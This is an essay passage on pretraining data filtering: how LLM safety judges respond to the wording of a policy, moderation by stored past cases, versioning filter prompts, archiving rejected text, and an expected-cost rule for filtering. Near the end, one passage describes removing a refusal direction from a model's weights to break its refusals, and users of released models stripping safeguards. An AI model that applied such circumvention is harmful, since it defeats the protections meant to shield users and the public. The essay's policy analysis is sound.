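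Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, had four small models judge whether AI agents had broken a safety policy, and varied the policy's meaning and wording separately. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32 to 71% of verdicts, nearly all in the expected direction, so the verdicts did depend on the policy's content. But rewording the policy without changing its meaning also changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the variation from repeating the same prompt. Moving the exceptions to the front had the largest effect in three of the four models.

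Real revisions are usually much smaller than a switch from strict to lenient. Suppose a developer relaxes one clause in the filter's prompt, which should change the verdict on 2% of texts, but the new wording accidentally changes another 9%. More than four-fifths of the changed verdicts would be unintended. The developer can catch these errors by running the old and new prompts on the same texts and having people read the cases where the verdicts differ.

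### Changing the examples instead of the rules

*Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CaseLaw, a system that stores its standard as a library of past decisions. For each new post, it finds the 16 most similar of 40,000 earlier cases and takes a vote among the labels of those that are similar enough. If none is similar enough, a person decides. Moderators change the standard by relabelling cases. If they relabelled a memoir as acceptable, for example, it would then count in favour of similar books.

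The researchers tested this on 50,000 posts from the Chinese platform RedNote, labelled for hostility between men and women. A revised policy with new exemptions changed the labels of 10,000 posts. CaseLaw's average precision (the share of posts given a label for which that label was correct) fell only from 84.6% to 82.9%, while a fine-tuned classifier's fell from 77.2% to 65.1%. A general model given the policy but no examples had low precision both before and after the revision, at about 50% and 46%.

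The comparison favours CaseLaw because its library contained the revised labels (about 8,000, if the changes were spread evenly), while the classifier apparently got no new training. So the experiment shows that relabelling works, but someone has to decide thousands of cases again, and the library still reflects their judgement.

### Who wrote the prompt, and which version

Hartmann and colleagues object that policy prompts move the choice of definition to whoever writes them, and that developers track prompt versions no more carefully than they tracked model versions. A company could quickly loosen a prompt without telling anyone, whereas changing a crowd-labelled classifier takes new labels and training. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) adds that a prompt "alone cannot govern its behavior absolutely", so publishing the policy doesn't fully disclose the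 standard in use.

Naming a standard's author and date partly answers the objection. In March 2026 OpenAI published policy prompts for protecting teenagers, announcing them in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). Anyone can read them and criticise OpenAI for a particular clause. A developer who copies them should record which version they used.

Hartmann and colleagues model their version control on a widely used open-source program for testing language models. Each test in that program has a version number. When a change would make new results incomparable with earlier ones, contributors raise the number and record the date and the reason. A similar record for a pretraining filter would need to include the exact classifier or judging model, the prompt, the threshold, and who supplied the labels and when. Maini and colleagues propose a report card for each dataset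 that shows the distribution of safety scores and how often phrases from 14 categories of harm appear. Outsiders could use it to see what is in the corpus, but they would learn more about the filter from a similar card for the discarded text.

Developers can also run their own copy of a filter so that it doesn't change without their knowledge, a protection Perspective's users lacked. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) lists protection against unexpected updates among the advantages of open safety tools.

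### Keeping the rejects and rescoring them

The British Board of Film Classification reviews its guidelines every four to five years, whether or not anyone has complained. A developer could review a filter on a fixed schedule too. Each review would need only one batch of fresh labels, while drift detectors need a steady supply, and setting the date in advance makes the review harder to put off.

If five people rate each of 500 removed documents and 500 kept ones, the review takes 5,000 ratings. If a fifth of the removed documents in the sample are acceptable by the new standard, the true share for all removed documents is probably between 16.5% and 23.5%. The sample should include some documents from the previous review and some new ones, to catch words that did not exist before. The developer can then retrain the classifier, run it over everything the old one rejected, and add the documents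 that pass to the next corpus.

This works only if the rejected text still exists. Storing it costs little. If a filter removed 5% of a corpus the size of Beam's, the rejected text would be about 1.2 trillion tokens, or roughly five terabytes at four bytes per token, which fits on one large hard drive. The larger problems are legal and ethical. Developers cannot legally keep child sexual abuse material, and a private archive of threats and personal details could leak. For contested text, a developer could keep only each page's address, crawl date and score. Hartmann and colleagues did something similar when they released Perspective's scores with record identifiers instead of the texts. They warn that some records may disappear, and a deleted memoir would also be lost unless an archive had copied it.

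Reviews also need repeated funding. Hartmann and colleagues note that research grants run out before the need for maintenance does. A company that releases a new model every few months has the money, but may see little reason to spend it on documents that no user will miss.

### A rule for deciding what to filter

A simple calculation can help with the choice between deleting a kind of text and keeping it. Let *p* be the chance that the standard reverses while the model is in use, so that people come to accept the text. Let *A* be the cost of wrongly lacking it, and *B* the harm from keeping it that later safeguards miss. Filtering turns out to be a mistake only if the standard reverses, so its expected cost is *p* × *A*. Keeping the text is a mistake only if the standard holds, which gives an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *B*. The developer should filter when

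*p* × *A* < (1 − *p*) × *B*

The numbers below are invented to show how the rule works.

| Text | *p* | *A* | *B* | Expected cost of filtering | Expected cost of keeping | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons instructions | 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 0.01 | 99 | Filter |
| Profanity in fiction | 0.4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | Keep |

The rule is equivalent to *p* < *B* / (*A* + *B*). For weapons instructions, the right-hand side is about 0.99, so a developer should filter them unless a reversal is almost certain. For profanity, it is about 0.17, so the decision depends on a guess about public opinion.

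Past surveys can improve that guess. Of the six terms that at least half of New Zealanders found totally unacceptable in 2018, two had dropped below half by 2021, which suggests a *p* of about a third over three years. Both were back above half by 2025, so the estimate depends on which survey years the developer compares. The developer's own confidence is a worse guide than surveys. Someone building a filter in 1934 would have put *p* close to zero for stories about interracial couples. They would probably also have set *A* too low, because they would not have asked the people whose testimony the filter removed.

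### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that the classifier makes no mistakes. Let *q* be the share of flagged text that is harmless even by today's standard. The expected loss is then *A* × (*q* + (1 − *q*) × *p*) from filtering and (1 − *q*) × (1 − *p*) × *B* from keeping the text. If *p* = 0.1, *A* = 2 and *B* = 1, a perfect classifier gives an expected loss of 0.2 from filtering and 0.9 from keeping, so the developer should filter. If half the flagged text is harmless, the losses become 1.1 and 0.45, so the developer should keep the text even though no norm has changed.

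It also assumes that filtering prevents all of *B*. Filtering for general toxicity may prevent little of it, since models can learn rudeness from the remaining text. Adding up harms also hides who suffers them. Deleting frank writing about gay life might slightly benefit many users and badly fail a few, which would count as a net benefit in a single total. Developers could also tag the text instead of filtering it or keeping it unmarked, which may avoid most of both *A* and *B*.

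Releasing a model's weights changes the calculation most, because *B* counts only the harm that later safeguards miss, and anyone who downloads the model can remove them. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, deleting one internal direction associated with refusal broke the refusals of every model tested, however it had been pretrained. A user of a tagged model can also ask for text with the "bad" marker. Suppose a kind of text would do 10 units of harm without safeguards and 1 unit with them. With *p* = 0.4 and *A* = 5, the expected loss is 2 from filtering the text and 0.6 from keeping it, so a company that keeps its weights private should keep the text. If the company releases the weights and users remove the safeguards, *B* rises to 10 and the expected loss from keeping the text rises to 6, so the company should filter it.

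For profanity, however, *B* stays small because the people who remove a safeguard to get swearing mostly want to read it. Releasing a model can also raise *A*, since nobody can recall the copies when the standard changes. A developer could reduce *A* by publishing the addresses of the contested pages it removed, so that anyone who disagrees with the filter can train the model on them. Publishing such a list for weapons instructions would help attackers find them.
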